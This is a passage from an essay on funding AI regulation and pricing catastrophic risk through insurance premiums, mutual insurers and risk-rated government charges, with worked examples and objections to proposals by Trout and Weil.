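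The discount looks somewhat larger when compared with profits or losses. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter operating losses of $567 million for Anthropic and $13.5 billion for OpenAI. A discount of $20 million a quarter would have reduced Anthropic's loss by 3.5% and OpenAI's by 0.15%. A company close to breaking even has more reason to care about a discount of this size.

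It is better to compare the discount with the cost of the safeguards that earn it. An $80 million annual discount would pay for 80 safety engineers at $1 million each, or for the $40 million safety package from the earlier example with $40 million left over. The $2 million discount on a $50 million policy would not cover either. But even $80 million would rarely cover the cost of delaying a model. At Anthropic's current revenue, a one-month delay would cost more than $80 million if it reduced that month's sales by 1.2%.

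An insurer might also offer a discount much smaller than 40%. Suppose it charges $200 million for $2 billion of cover because it sees a 2% yearly chance of a full claim and wants a large margin for uncertainty. If the safety package halves that chance, expected claims fall from $40 million to $20 million. An insurer that passed on only this saving would reduce the premium by 10%. It would offer 40% only if the safeguards also made it confident enough about the remaining risk to give up much of its margin.

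If the insurer were a mutual, refunds would reduce the incentive further. If it returned three quarters of each premium after several years with few claims, the $80 million difference in premiums between a safe member and a dangerous one would shrink to $20 million.

The incentive will also weaken as developers grow, unless the required cover grows too. OpenAI expects its revenue to reach $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). A premium on $2 billion of cover can pay for safety staff and equipment at a company of that size, but it seems unlikely to determine when the company releases its next model.

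### Separating the regulator's costs from the price of harm

A government could charge developers a flat or size-scaled fee for the regulator's costs and a separate risk-rated charge for expected harm, so that one payment wouldn't have to serve both purposes. Separating them would also fit the legal limits on fees better, because the fee would recover only what the regulator spends, and a new law could authorise the risk-rated charge.

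Suppose the two developers with expected harm of $10 million and $40 million a year split New York's $10.4 million budget equally and also pay premiums equal to their expected harm. The safer one pays $15.2 million in total and the other pays $45.2 million. If the more dangerous developer cuts its expected harm to $30 million, it saves $10 million. If New York charged developers only for its own budget and divided it by risk, the same cut would save $520,000.

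Separate charges would also protect the regulator's income, because a fee based on revenue would be steadier than one based on risk. If the regulator were funded by a fifth of the risk-rated charges in this example, it would receive $10 million a year. If both developers halved their risk, its income would fall to $5 million, although it would have just as many companies to inspect. It would also have a reason to exaggerate the remaining danger.

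The charge for harm might be split into an insurance premium for the first few billion dollars and a government charge for harm that neither the developer nor its insurer could pay for. For example, a developer with $20 billion of assets and a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster could not pay for most of that harm.

| Part of the loss | Who bears it | Expected cost a year |
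|---|---|---|
| First $2 billion | The insurer | $0.2 million |
| Next $20 billion | The developer | $2 million |
| Last $78 billion | Victims or taxpayers | $7.8 million |

The government would charge $7.8 million, since the developer already has a reason to prevent the rest of the loss. If the disaster would also destroy half the value of the developer's assets, the charge should rise to $8.8 million. A much bigger problem is that the true chance of a disaster could easily be one in 1,000, which would make the original charge $78 million.

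The government could use the second charge to fund a promise to compensate victims, or collect it as a tax without promising anything. Trout and colleagues prefer an explicit promise, because voters will expect the government to step in after a disaster anyway, and promising in advance lets it demand better security and more openness from developers as well as money. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of dangerous abilities, which no private evaluator could produce. Trout and colleagues contrast this arrangement with the American guarantee for terrorism insurance, which they call a straight subsidy and which may have made policyholders less careful.

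### Objections and replies

Developers would lobby whoever set the ratings, because tens of millions of dollars would depend on each one. In a mutual, developers would own the insurer that rates them. They would have some reason to be strict, because each would help pay for the others' accidents, but only up to the policy limit of $2 billion. All of them could gain from standards that ignored harm above that limit. A government would therefore need some control over how the mutual rates its members.

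Insurers might also lobby for laws that reduce developers' liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people push for more liability, and that a study of changes to American accident law in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. This is only partly reassuring, because injured people had lawyers in those debates, while most victims of a future AI catastrophe don't yet know they have anything at stake.

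Compulsory cover could also protect the companies that already lead the industry from competition. A $200 million premium is about 0.25% of Anthropic's current revenue but a third of the revenue of a developer that earns $600 million. Trout would limit the mandate to the most advanced developers and, if it reached smaller ones, scale the required cover to their activity. Barring captives might also help smaller developers, because if the largest companies left the market to insure themselves, insurers might not sell to anyone else. But a newcomer would need to buy cover from a mutual owned by its rivals, which could keep it out unless the law gave it a right to join on fair terms.

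Weil is less troubled by high premiums. He argues that if a developer can't afford insurance for what it wants to do, the system is steering it away from work that isn't worth the risk. That follows only if the premium is close to the expected harm the policy covers. If an insurer charges 10% of the policy limit to cover a 2% chance of a full-limit claim, the developer pays five times the expected claims, and the premium could stop some work worth doing.

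People may also treat a payment as permission. In a 2000 study, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that parents in Haifa collected their children late more often after day-care centres introduced a small fine, and continued to do so after the centres dropped it. A developer that has paid for its risk might likewise feel entitled to take it, particularly if the charge is negligible relative to its finances.

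Weil's version partly answers this objection, because buying insurance would not give a developer legal immunity. The objection is stronger against Trout's state guarantee, under which the government takes over the liability once the developer has paid. In either case, a government could keep some acts illegal no matter how much a developer pays, such as releasing a model that fails a basic security test.

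Some harms are too large for any fund to cover. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which a fund collecting $1 billion a year would need 16,000 years to save. A charge could still discourage developers from risking such a disaster, even if it couldn't pay for the damage. If the charge equaled the expected harm, a yearly chance of one in 1,000 would make it $16 billion a year, almost a third of OpenAI's current revenue, which would surely change the company's plans. A chance of one in a million would make it $16 million. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, so the government's choice of estimate would largely determine whether the charge changed developers' behavior.

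Weil suggests making all frontier developers share liability for a catastrophe caused by any of them, as reactor owners do, with public money as a backstop. Sharing liability would put more assets at stake, but it could not compensate anyone if a disaster destroyed the courts or killed most of the people it harmed. If a government thought such a disaster was reasonably likely, it would have a better case for banning the work than for charging developers to do it.

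That would require direct regulation, which critics fear private insurance would displace. Legislators might decide that insurers were already handling the problem, and so never hire the experts a regulator needs. Trout calls this a warranted concern, but argues that private and public regulation can support each other. Insurers behave better when they expect the government to step in if they don't, and they sometimes test a safety measure before lobbying to make it compulsory, as they did with airbags.

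Weil considers it an advantage that the government could oversee insurers without having AI expertise. This seems risky for the catastrophes that premiums don't reflect. Weil wants public oversight of those, and the officials responsible would have to understand AI models well enough to recognise dangers that insurers had no financial reason to look for. The regulator's part of a hybrid charge could pay these officials' salaries.
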